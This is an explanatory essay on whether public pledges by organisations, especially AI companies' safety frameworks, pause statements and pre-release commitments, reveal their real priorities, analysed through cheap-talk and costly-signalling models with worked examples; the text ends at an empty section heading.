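# Do organisations' public commitments reveal their true priorities?

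## What it means for a commitment to carry information

Companies, governments and charities often publicly promise to put some aim, such as safety, the climate or staff welfare, ahead of profit or growth. Outsiders then have to judge whether the promise helps them predict what the organisation will do when that aim conflicts with profit or growth. In a recent example, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published *People must remain in control of the future* on November 30, 2026. The statement calls for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may become relative to people. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future by building it, and that every leading AI company should be willing to make the same commitment.

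OpenAI may really be willing to forgo the most valuable product it could ever make, or any AI company may be willing to publish the same words, since few people object to human control and nobody has yet had to choose between it and such a product. In support of the first reading, NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models in September, at what the company called a "real competitive cost". In support of the second, Altman described the new proposal as "a high-level idea", and the software blog Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, pointed out that it had no numeric threshold, timeline or body to enforce it.

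### Commitments and priorities

A commitment, or pledge, is an organisation's public statement that it will do or refrain from something, either unconditionally or under stated conditions. An organisation prioritises one aim over another if it gives up the second for the first when they conflict. A company that funds a safety team in a good year reveals little about its priorities, because it doesn't have to give up another aim to do so. It reveals much more if it holds back a finished product while a rival releases one.

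The definition rests on conduct because an organisation has no single mind that could hold a "true" priority. It has a board, investors, a sales department and a safety team, and the balance among them shifts with funding rounds and resignations. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) argues that an AI developer's declaration of ethical principles can be an honest report of what the people who wrote it intend and still be useless as a guide to what the company will do. The people who write a commitment may also leave. In 2019 OpenAI called its language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full. Dario Amodei, who led the research team behind GPT-2, now runs a rival company, Anthropic.

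An organisation can hold conflicting positions even at the same time. In November 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a federal AI law should mostly set a minimum and leave American states free to go further. Six weeks earlier, according to Tech Trenches, the press had obtained a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress and that would have overridden several kinds of state rule. Anthropic then said it would revise that part. The company may not have had a single real view for outsiders to find in either document.

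Conduct is better evidence, though it also needs interpreting. In the same essay Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the initial training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment (making the model's behaviour fit human intentions). He called the delay substantial in an industry where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, although a sacrifice does not usually raise a company's share price. The rise is weak evidence, however, because index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close, as Tech Trenches noted. The same blog raised a harder problem, that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date.

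A single episode like this cannot establish a priority. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, sometimes does not, and at other times has its actions dictated by circumstances. An outsider can only hope to estimate a tendency across many such conflicts.

### Four kinds of commitment

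Pledges differ in how much an observer would have to see to tell that the organisation had broken them. Statements of value are the hardest to check, because they describe what an organisation cares about without naming an act or a date. Examples include OpenAI's stated preference for no superintelligence over uncontrolled superintelligence, and Amodei's remark that AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Amodei's remark is phrased as a conditional promise, but its condition is a belief inside the company. Mowshowitz found no explanation of why Amodei expected to notice if that belief was false and then act accordingly.

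Published goals name a result and usually a deadline, as when a manufacturer promises to halve its emissions by 2030. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), under which each would publish a policy on severe risks by the next summit, in France in early 2025. Anyone can check whether a company has published such a policy. The nonprofit METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In December 2025, its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies that had one, including ten of the sixteen Seoul companies.

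A promise about procedure commits an organisation to certain steps but leaves the outcome open. In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the White House that they would red-team their models, which means having testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. Ee and O’Brien observed in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had not explained how the results would affect the decision to release. A company could therefore find a serious danger and release the model anyway without breaking its promise. Anthropic made another procedural promise in a November 2026 post, saying it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model (one at the leading edge of ability) to improve later ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days in the same post, as The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Safety research is exempt from the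 wait, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research.

In an if-then commitment, an organisation promises to take a stated step if a stated condition is met. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form for AI: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will delay the model if they are not. People who disagree about how soon a danger will arrive can still agree on what should happen when it does. Such a commitment requires safeguards if the danger arrives, but little beyond testing if it never does.

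A company can make a conditional commitment whose condition will never be met. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' safety practices, recommended that where a measure would be costly and ineffective for one company alone, the company should promise to take it once all its leading rivals give assurances that they will too. Tech Trenches dismissed an earlier Anthropic pledge of this sort because one of the rivals would always refuse. Both points can be right. AI Lab Watch also wanted the company to explain how it could get those assurances, and a company that does so and then seeks them reveals something about its priorities even if a rival refuses.

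### Safety frameworks and pre-release commitments

The Seoul companies each promised to publish a safety framework, which explains what dangerous abilities the company tests its AI models for and what it will do if it finds them. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known biological threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At a higher threshold, "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development.

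A company uses a lot of judgement in deciding whether a model has reached a threshold in its framework. The ideal test of whether a model could guide a novice to a weapon would compare novices who try with the model to a control group without it. Nobody can run that experiment, so companies mostly use much easier tests, such as questions about biology, and reason that a model that fails the easy test would also fail the hard task. The Carnegie Endowment recommended leaving a margin, so that safeguards start when a model seems near the threshold. A model may also look weaker in testing than it is if the testers prompt it poorly.

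The Seoul signatories made the most demanding kind of commitment, promising "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Of the twelve frameworks that METR examined, nine contained conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. All twelve also included provisions for revision, and the Seoul text allowed the companies' approaches to "evolve", provided that they explained the changes publicly.

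Pre-release commitments are promises that a company makes before it releases a model, and often before the model exists, about how it will test, protect or withhold it. They are particularly hard for outsiders to judge. When the company makes the promise, no model has reached the threshold that triggers it, so signing demands almost nothing of the company, whether or not it means to keep its word. The company itself may not know what it will have to give up to keep the promise. When a model does reach the threshold, the promise is tested inside the company, on a model that the public has not seen.

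The existence of a framework is less informative now that California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers of frontier models to write, publish and comply with one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* described an emerging consensus on such rules among American states and abroad. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit the legal requirements, but kept the Preparedness Framework, parts of which go further, as its foundation. Mowshowitz remarked that Anthropic also has one document for the California law and another "for real". Where every large developer must publish a framework, only the parts that go beyond the legal minimum can distinguish one developer from another.

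### How much a pledge should move an estimate

Game theory describes the outsider's problem in terms of a sender, who makes a statement, and a receiver, who has to decide what to believe. The receiver wants to know a hidden fact about the sender, called its type. Here, the type is whether the organisation is sincere, meaning that it would put the promised aim first when that requires a large sacrifice. A pledge carries information to the extent that one type is more likely to make it than the other. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability that a sincere organisation makes the pledge by the probability that an insincere one does. The receiver multiplies the earlier odds of sincerity by this ratio to get the new odds.

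Suppose that 30 of 100 firms are sincere. If a pledge is popular, and 90% of sincere firms and 80% of insincere ones make it, then 27 sincere and 56 insincere firms have pledged. The chance that a pledging firm is sincere is 27 in 83, or about 33%. If the pledge is more demanding, and only 70% of sincere firms and 10% of insincere ones make it, then 21 sincere and 7 insincere firms have pledged, and the chance rises to 75%.

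| | Popular pledge | Demanding pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere firms that pledge | 27 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Insincere firms that pledge | 56 of 70 | 7 of 70 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.125 | 7 |
| Chance that a pledging firm is sincere | 33% | 75% |
| Chance that a silent firm is sincere | 18% | 12.5% |

Refusing the popular pledge is stronger evidence than signing it, because refusal lowers the estimate by about twelve points, while signing raises it by less than three. Several weak pledges together also add little evidence. Three independent pledges, each with a ratio of 1.125, would raise the estimate only to 38%, and real pledges are rarely independent, because a firm that signs one for show will probably sign the next for the same reason. The demanding pledge also has a drawback, because nine sincere firms did not make it.

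Sincere and insincere organisations pool when they send the same message, in which case the likelihood ratio is 1 and the receiver learns nothing about their type. They separate when their messages differ, which lets the receiver identify each type. Most real pledges fall somewhere between, though the White House commitments look close to pooling. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the public conduct of sixteen companies against them. The average was 53% and the highest score, OpenAI's, was 83.3%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Some of the low scores may reflect secrecy, since the researchers could count only what companies had disclosed. Still, all sixteen had made the commitments, so a receiver could not have predicted from that alone which would score well.

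Nobody can look up the percentages for a real pledge, and they change over time. Rosenstock warned that once people start rewarding a signal, organisations that want only the reward learn to send it, and the signal gradually becomes less informative. A receiver therefore has to keep asking how easily an insincere organisation could now make the same pledge.

### Revealing, predicting and changing conduct

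The likelihood ratio in the example concerns an organisation's type, but people who argue about pledges often mean something else. They tend to confuse three questions: whether a pledge reveals a priority the organisation already had, whether it predicts what the organisation will do, and whether making it changes what the organisation does.

The answers can differ for the same pledge. A company that cares nothing for safety but obeys the law will carry out the framework that California makes it publish, so the framework predicts its conduct without revealing a priority. Conversely, founders may pledge sincerely and then lose control of the company to investors who do not share their aims. A pledge can also change conduct whatever the motive behind it. AI Lab Watch argued that announcing a good action makes a company more likely to take it and encourages others to follow. This might work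 partly through planning, as Anthropic reported that several of its teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have the safeguards in its own policy ready in time. Amodei described another way, in which recruits tell the companies they turned down that a safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and those companies then take an interest in the practice. Mowshowitz thought this effect was usually good but suspected that some candidates cite such practices to fit in, which would mislead the other companies about what attracts staff.

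If firms that pledge turn out to be safer than firms that do not, the pledge may have made them safer, or careful firms may have been the ones that signed. An investor who only wants a forecast can ignore the difference, but it matters to a regulator who is considering asking careless firms for pledges, because if signing never changed anyone's conduct, the new pledges would not make those firms safer.

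There are four main views on when a pledge should change an outsider's mind. Sceptics hold that insincere organisations can make a pledge as easily as sincere ones when it requires no sacrifice and nobody can check or enforce it. Economists call such pledges cheap talk and have modelled them formally. On the signalling view, outsiders should believe the promises and acts that an insincere organisation would lose too much by copying. On the reputation view, a promise that requires no sacrifice to make can still bind an organisation, because customers, staff, voters or investors will punish it for breaking a public promise. On the deception view, organisations make some promises to mislead outsiders or deflect pressure. Where insincere organisations have more pressure to deflect, they can be more likely than sincere ones to make a pledge (a likelihood ratio below 1), which makes the pledge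 a reason to trust an organisation less.

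## The sceptical view: statements that cost nothing say little

Sceptics regard most public pledges as cheap talk. Pre-release commitments often come close to cheap talk, because a company can sign them before they require any sacrifice and revise them later. How much outsiders can learn from such talk depends on how far the company's interests differ from theirs.

### A company that wants to look a little better than it is

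The standard model of cheap talk comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A sender knows a number that the receiver doesn't. The sender says something about it, at no cost, and the receiver then acts on what they believe. If the two have identical interests, the sender can tell the truth, and if their interests are directly opposed, the receiver should ignore everything the sender says. Crawford and Sobel worked out what happens when their interests only partly align.

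Let the number, θ, be how far safety would override revenue inside a company, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). The outsider starts by treating every value as equally likely, so their best guess is 0.5. After hearing from the company they settle on an estimate, *a*, which they want to be as close to θ as possible. The company wants the estimate to be higher than the truth by a bias, *b*. Both dislike large misses much more than small ones:

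outsider's loss = (θ − a)²  company's loss = (θ + b − a)²

Suppose *b* is 0.1 and outsiders believe any figure a company gives them. A company at 0.5 would then claim 0.6. Outsiders who understood this would subtract 0.1 from every claim, and the company would respond by claiming 0.7. Companies would add back any discount outsiders applied, so claims cannot reliably convey exact figures. Crawford and Sobel proved that a sender in this position can credibly communicate only the range it falls within.

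In the simplest case, companies below some cutoff *c* send a "low" message and companies above it send a "high" one. The outsider's best estimate is the middle of the matching range, which is *c*/2 after "low" and (1 + *c*)/2 after "high". A company exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between the two messages. If it preferred "high", companies just below it would also send "high", and the cutoff would move. The estimate this company wants, *c* + *b*, therefore has to lie halfway between the outsider's two estimates, which gives *c* = ½ − 2*b*.

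With a bias of 0.1 the cutoff is 0.3, so the only messages the outsider can believe are "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", which lead to estimates of 0.15 and 0.65. A company at 0.3 wants an estimate of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so it does not mind which message it sends. A company at 0.2 wants an estimate of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it sends the low message. It tells the truth only because the high message would make it look far better than it wants to look. With a bias of 0.25 the cutoff falls to zero, so no company is left to send the low message and the outsider's estimate stays at 0.5 whatever they hear.

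A smaller bias allows more messages. In the MIT lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, Wolitzky (2024) derives the general rule that each range must be 4*b* wider than the one below it, which limits how many ranges fit between 0 and 1.

| Bias | Most messages an outsider can believe | Cutoffs | Fall in the outsider's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | six, from 0.02 to 0.74 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 81% |
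| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

The most flattering message is always the least precise. With a bias of 0.1, 70% of companies send the high message, which raises the outsider's estimate by only 0.15, while the low message lowers it by 0.35. Similarly, outsiders learn more when a company refuses a popular pledge than when it signs one. Longer statements don't add information either. A company may publish fifty pages on its devotion to safety, but if outsiders can believe only two messages about its priorities, they learn only that the priority it gives safety is above 0.3.

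Even these messages may not inform outsiders. If outsiders ignore every pledge, companies have no reason to choose their words carefully, and outsiders are right to ignore careless pledges. Economists call this outcome babbling, and it is possible at any level of bias. Crawford and Sobel thought it more natural to expect the most informative outcome, which leaves both sides better off on average. But their model assumes that a company wants to look only somewhat better than it is. A company that wants the highest possible estimate, whatever the truth, can't say anything believable about its place on this scale.

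### One statement, two audiences

Companies usually speak to more than one audience. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) considered a firm that wants rating agencies to rate its bonds highly and its union to make modest wage demands. If it spoke to each privately, it would always tell the agencies it was doing well and the union it was doing badly, so neither should believe it. When both are listening, its incentives to lie conflict and may cancel out, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call mutual discipline.

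Now suppose that an AI company is either cautious or commercial, and that worried citizens reward caution while investors reward commerce. A cautious company that is recognised as cautious gains 3 points with citizens and loses 1 with investors, compared with passing for commercial. A commercial company that is recognised as commercial gains 3 with investors and loses 1 with citizens, compared with passing for cautious. Either company gains 2 overall by telling the truth in public, so outsiders can believe its public statements. But if citizens can vote for strict regulation, the commercial company might lose 4 points with them instead of 1. It would then do better by claiming to be cautious too, and the public statement would carry no information.

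Adding an audience can also make a conversation less honest than it would have been in private. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of treaty talks, which might become mere posturing if every word were public. Similarly, a company might describe a weakness in its safeguards frankly to a regulator but say nothing of substance if investors could also hear.

A speaker may prefer to stay vague even when listeners would believe a clear statement. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with two candidates for one promotion, each of whom will stay at the firm as long as she thinks she has a fair chance. The boss can keep both by saying nothing, because naming the favourite would drive the other away. An AI company is in the same position if investors assume that it will keep building and citizens assume that it would stop in time.

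In June 2026, critics accused Anthropic of exploiting this position. The company had published *When AI Builds Itself*, by its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research arm (Quartz, 2026). They warned that AI systems might soon design their own successors with little human help. They wrote that it would be good for the world "to have the option to slow or temporarily ..." (quoted in Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

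Readers interpreted Anthropic's statement differently. Nolan's (2026) headline for *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* had the company urging a global pause. Quartz described a call for a mechanism that would let developers and governments slow down together. The Jakarta Post's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) added the company's warning that if only one developer stopped, its rivals would race ahead. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence objected that Anthropic had not called for a pause and had chosen words that would please both people who fear AI and people who want it faster. Investors were also listening. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to go public a few days earlier, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion.

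The company's defenders replied that it is coherent to want the option of a pause without wanting a pause now. Anthropic had also explained its reluctance to act alone, saying that without global coordination, companies would face hard decisions about safety under competitive pressure (quoted in Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause*, 2026). Clark and Favaro promised to organise discussions about coordination and publish the results, which anyone can check.

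The sentence about the option to slow down is still poor evidence of Anthropic's priorities. A company that never meant to slow down could have endorsed it too, because the option depends on an agreement among rivals and governments, and no such agreement existed. It is harder to prove that the vagueness was deliberate, since a company that was unsure might have written much the same. Anthropic could have reduced the doubt by saying which rivals would have to join and what checks it would need before it agreed to stop.

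### Why chief executives make vague promises

Majzoubi, Murray and Mayew (2026), in *Shaping expectations, losing flexibility*, studied vagueness on a much larger scale. They gathered transcripts of more than 69,000 earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors and analysts. The calls were held between 2010 and 2022 by firms in the S&P 1500, an index of American companies. The researchers used large language models to identify promises because keyword lists were unreliable. They counted a statement as a promise if it committed the firm to a favourable result firmly enough that failure would damage its credibility. They found 74,017 promises, or about one per call.

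Chief executives made more promises when they had credibility to build, such as early in the job or after missing an earnings target. Women, who often face more scrutiny, also made more. In uncertain conditions, chief executives promised less, set longer or vaguer deadlines and used less specific language. Fuqua School of Business' *The Power and Peril of CEO Promises* gives the example "We're going to be very aggressive in growing our mobile broadband franchise". The researchers say that such wording creates a "zone of acceptable fulfillment". It is hard to think of a result that would clearly break this promise. In Schulich School of Business' *New Schulich Research Reveals the Double-Edged Nature of CEO Promises*, Majzoubi said that vaguer promises let executives manage expectations while keeping flexibility.

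Deadlines also varied with the subject. The average deadline was about 11.5 months away, but it was 33.7 months for promises about sustainability and 28.7 months for promises about diversity. Mayew thought that problems that take longer to solve need longer deadlines. That may well be right, though a distant deadline also means that people must wait longer to find out whether a promise has been broken.

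Each additional broken promise was associated with about 22% higher odds that the board would dismiss the chief executive, which counts against a sweeping version of the sceptical view. Poor performance may explain part of this link, since struggling firms both miss their targets and replace their leaders. Even so, an executive who gives investors a figure and a date is taking a risk, so the sceptical argument about statements without consequences does not apply. Executives seem to know about the risk, because they withdraw the figure and the date when it rises.

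However, a single vague pledge may mean very little. In *CEO Clarity*, Dzieliński, Wagner and Zeckhauser looked at how often chief executives used words such as "probably" and "maybe" on earnings calls. They concluded that clarity was a matter of personal style and that uncertainty in the company's business did not explain it. Majzoubi and colleagues studied promises rather than tentative speech in general, so both may be right. An outsider can allow for style by comparing a speaker's promises with one another. Mayew observed that chief executives now describe their near-term spending on data centres in detail but will not say what it will earn or when. A leader's manner of speaking would not explain why a company gave dates for its next products but none for its safeguards.

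### What sceptics say about AI companies

In February 2023 OpenAI published a statement on how it would handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people. Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, asked readers to imagine a similar statement from ExxonMobil, in which the oil company praises environmentalists and promises to do everything they want "in the future, when climate change starts to be a real threat". Alexander asked whether there would be a single moment when climate change became a real threat, and why it had not already come. He suspected that even an honest oil company would keep pumping oil while it waited for final proof.

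Alexander granted that the promise was more believable from OpenAI, because warming does more harm with every fraction of a degree, whereas AI might be harmless up to some level and dangerous beyond it. But he objected that each advance below that level left researchers less time to learn how to control what came next. He also examined a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, typically once that project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. He asked who would calculate the chance, define AGI and decide which projects were safety-conscious. He thought the promise would begin to mean something if OpenAI settled these questions in advance, as ExxonMobil's would if the company were legally bound to change course at 1.5 degrees of warming.

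Alexander's complaint is about promises in which the company both defines the condition and judges whether it has been met. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, is more dismissive. When Anthropic dropped several commitments from its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026, he wrote that he had never had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quoted him asking other people to stop "always be[ing] surprised in the same direction" when he turned out to be right to call the policy empty. Yudkowsky also said that his cynicism should be judged only by how things end up, with no credit to companies for promises they have not yet had to keep.

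His rule is a good guard against premature praise, but it measures how often companies break their promises, not whether those promises are informative. If nine in ten companies broke their word, a cynic would usually be right, but companies that had pledged might still be more careful than those that had refused. Calling this policy "empty" also goes too far. Mowshowitz believes that Anthropic broke important promises, but he credits it with adopting stronger safeguards under the policy and with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. A policy can change what a company does when following it takes little sacrifice, yet fail to bind the company when it takes more.

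The sceptics have a better argument, which is that some people believed the company's assurances. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the receiver knows the sender's bias and discounts what they hear, but some of the people who heard these assurances evidently didn't discount them enough. Critics of the Business Roundtable's 2019 pledge, in which American chief executives promised to serve workers and communities as well as shareholders, also worried that outsiders would take the promise at face value.

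### When interests partly agree

Opponents of the sceptical view can also use the sceptics' model to reply. With a bias of 0.1, a free and unverifiable message still removes 63% of the outsider's expected squared error. Some companies may well have a small bias, because seeming far more cautious than they are could lose them customers who need new products on time, and would disappoint staff who had joined because of that caution.

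The bias in the model is the gap between how the company is and how it wants to look. AI executives who want to avoid a catastrophe as much as anyone does may still want more trust than they deserve, because trust brings recruits and wards off regulation. Nobody has measured this bias for an AI company, and the result depends heavily on it. The 63% falls to 27% if the bias doubles, and to zero if it grows a little more.

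Later theorists are more optimistic about statements that require no sacrifice. Wolitzky describes a seller who wants to sell either of two products and doesn't care which. Buyers should ignore the claim that both are excellent, but they can believe the seller about which is better, because the seller gains nothing by naming the wrong one. In the example, this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. By the same reasoning, an AI company might be believable when it says that its model is more dangerous in biology than in hacking, even if nobody should believe it about how safe the model is overall. Wolitzky warns that such results may be fragile. A seller who earns slightly more on one product may recommend it for that reason, and a company might likewise name the danger that is cheaper to guard against. Even an accurate ranking of dangers would not show what the company would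 give up to avoid them.

Aybas and Callander (2024) found that when a problem is complex enough, a biased expert can be credible without giving up any influence over the decision. In simple settings the decision maker holds the power, so the expert is tempted to deceive unless messages are imprecise. The expert has no need to deceive in their complex setting, because there the expert holds the power. AI is certainly complex, but this result is awkward support for trusting AI companies, because the expert is credible as a result of getting the decision they want. Someone deciding whether to let a company do what it wants first needs to know its priorities.

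### When rival companies say different things

If warning about AI were simply good publicity, every AI company would do it. Alexander passed on a theory from the writer Brian Chau that a company calling itself dangerous sounds exciting and innovative without seeming to boast. But only some companies have given such warnings. Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said that AI could cause human extinction. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for large AI models, said that he had never worried about the technology. Because these companies did not all say the same thing, their statements carry some information, even though a company can make such statements without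 giving anything up.

Companies' public statements may reflect their circumstances. In 2023 a young AI company needed researchers, many of whom were worried about AI, while a large established one had more to lose from regulation. Each may have said what suited it. Sam Altman's statements also changed as his role did. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In November 2023, as head of OpenAI, which by then had a famous product, he said that he did not think we would all go extinct. He may have changed his mind for good reasons, but the earlier statement is better evidence of what he believed in 2015 than the later one is of what he believed in 2023, because he had less to protect in 2015.

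Comparing rivals' statements can also help keep them honest. Wolitzky describes a receiver who asks two senders about a fact they both know and responds to any disagreement with something both would hate. Under that threat, both can do best by telling the truth. Leading AI companies know many of the same things about the technology, so a government could compare what they say about its dangers and impose strict rules when their accounts conflict. But no rival knows what Anthropic or OpenAI would sacrifice for safety, so this method does not reveal their priorities. Nor do the companies' warnings about AI, since those that warned of extinction went on to build the most capable models.

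Differences between written commitments are more relevant. Not every framework that METR examined has conditions for halting deployment or development. If including such a clause carried no risk, a company that cares only about appearances should include it. The companies that left it out may have thought that nobody would notice, or they may have feared that a court, a regulator or their own staff might one day hold them to it. In the second case, the companies that included the clause were taking a risk that others had declined.

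## The signalling view: believe what would be too expensive to fake

A company that puts a halting clause in its safety framework takes a greater risk if it never intends to halt. Supporters of the signalling view look for differences like this between sincere and insincere companies. A large sacrifice doesn't show sincerity on its own, because an insincere company may also find it worth making.

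### Spence's condition

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how employers can choose among applicants whose ability they can't see. For the sake of argument he assumed that education does nothing to make people more productive. Employers can still learn from a degree if able people find it easier to get. Spence's *Signaling, Screening, and Information* puts the difference into symbols. A year of education costs one group of people *c*₁ dollars in money and effort, and costs another group a smaller sum, *c*₂. Suppose that the second group is also the more productive one, and that employers pay an extra *B* to anyone with at least *e* years of education. Only the second group will study that long if

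*c*₂*e* < *B* < *c*₁*e*

because the extra pay then covers the cost for able people and falls short of it for everyone else.

The same condition applies to an AI company that delays a model to show that it puts safety first. Suppose a six-month delay costs any company 12 in revenue, but a safety-first company values the lower risk at 6, so its net cost is 6. If outsiders' trust is worth 10, the safety-first company gains 4 by delaying and a profit-first company would lose 2, so only the safety-first company delays and outsiders can tell them apart. If trust is worth 15, the safety-first company gains 9 and the profit-first company gains 3, so both delay and outsiders learn nothing from the delay, even though neither company's costs have changed.

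This assumes that outsiders keep trusting every company that delays. They would probably catch on, and the reward for delaying would shrink. If 30 out of 100 companies are safety-first, the reward is proportional to outsiders' confidence, and full trust is worth 15, then copying stops being worthwhile once confidence falls below 80%, because 80% of 15 is 12. Only seven or eight profit-first companies can join in before that happens. More would join if full trust were worth more.

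| Value of full trust | Profit-first companies that delay (of 70) | Chance that a delaying company is safety-first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 15 | 7 or 8 | 80% |
| 20 | 20 | 60% |
| 30 | 45 | 40% |
| 40 or more | 70 | 30% |

A safety-first company can deter imitators by delaying longer. If costs rise in proportion to time, an eight-month delay would cost it 8 and a profit-first company 16, so the profit-first company would not copy the delay for a reward of 15. A cautious company therefore has to spend more to prove its caution when a reputation for caution becomes more valuable.

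### Four kinds of cost

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways a state's leaders can gain credibility. They can sink costs by spending money straight away, for example by mobilising troops. They can also tie their own hands with a public threat or promise, so that their own citizens will punish them if they go back on it, a penalty known as an audience cost. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) points out that these differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether the amount depends on the sender keeping its word. Combining these differences in other ways gives two more kinds, which Quek calls installment costs and reducible costs.

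| | Cost is the same whether or not the company keeps its word | Cost depends on whether the company keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid now** | Sunk: a company gives money to groups that secure public software | Reducible: a company builds safeguards before any of its models needs them |
| **Paid later** | Installment: a company takes on yearly inspections by an outside auditor | Tied hands: a company promises in public not to release a model that fails a safety test |

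Reducible costs are the least familiar of the four. A company that builds safeguards early wastes the money only if it breaks its promise to use them and releases its model without them, since keeping the promise would have required building them anyway. Quek compares this to packing your bags before threatening to move out. Packing is a nuisance, but it makes leaving easier, so the threat becomes more believable.

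The sender may stop paying installment costs, a weakness that sunk costs lack. A company can cancel its inspections after two years, for example. Quek notes that such a signal may need tied hands to support it, such as a public promise to continue the inspections.

Most real signals mix several kinds of cost. When the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country, construction is a sunk cost, while maintenance and the risk of an accident are instalments. Similarly, an AI company with a safety team has already paid to recruit it, keeps paying salaries, and would face awkward questions if it disbanded the team.

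### What receivers believe

Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults, recruited online in December 2017. Each participant read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. The description gave X's signal one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly". Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

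| Kind of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

With sunk costs and tied hands, a high cost made the threat more credible than no cost did, but a low cost didn't. One explanation, which Quek takes from Fearon, is that a half-hearted signal suggests the sender was unwilling to send a stronger one. Reducible costs helped even when they were low. The evidence that installment costs help is weak, because a gap as large as the one between no cost and high cost would arise by chance about 15% of the time even if these costs had no effect. Quek suggests that people discount costs the sender hasn't yet incurred.

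Comparisons within each row are more reliable than comparisons between rows, because participants were evidently responding to the wording as well as to the costs. A threat with no sunk cost is the same as a threat with no tied-hands cost, yet the average ratings in the zero-cost column range from 3.11 to 4.45, a gap larger than the effect of a high sunk cost.

The experiments also measured what receivers believe, as distinct from whether senders are sincere. In earlier experiments that Quek reports, senders whom the experimenter had given more reason to fight were more likely to sink costs, so the signal was informative. But receivers were just as likely to back down without the signal as with it, so they did not use the information it offered.

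Job markets offer some evidence about senders. Prasanna Parasurama, a researcher quoted by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, said that applicants used to stand out by writing very good cover letters, until generative AI "completely eroded that signal". In Spence's terms, a good letter used to take more effort than a half-interested applicant would make, and now it takes almost none. Parasurama's team ran field experiments on large online labour markets in which workers could pay a small amount to signal interest or availability. The payments helped applicants and employers find each other, and the matches lasted. A small payment can be enough because a half-interested applicant has little to gain from any one job. An AI company has far more to gain from public trust, so even an insincere one would probably make a small gesture.

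### Why "we will be careful" is harder to prove than a threat

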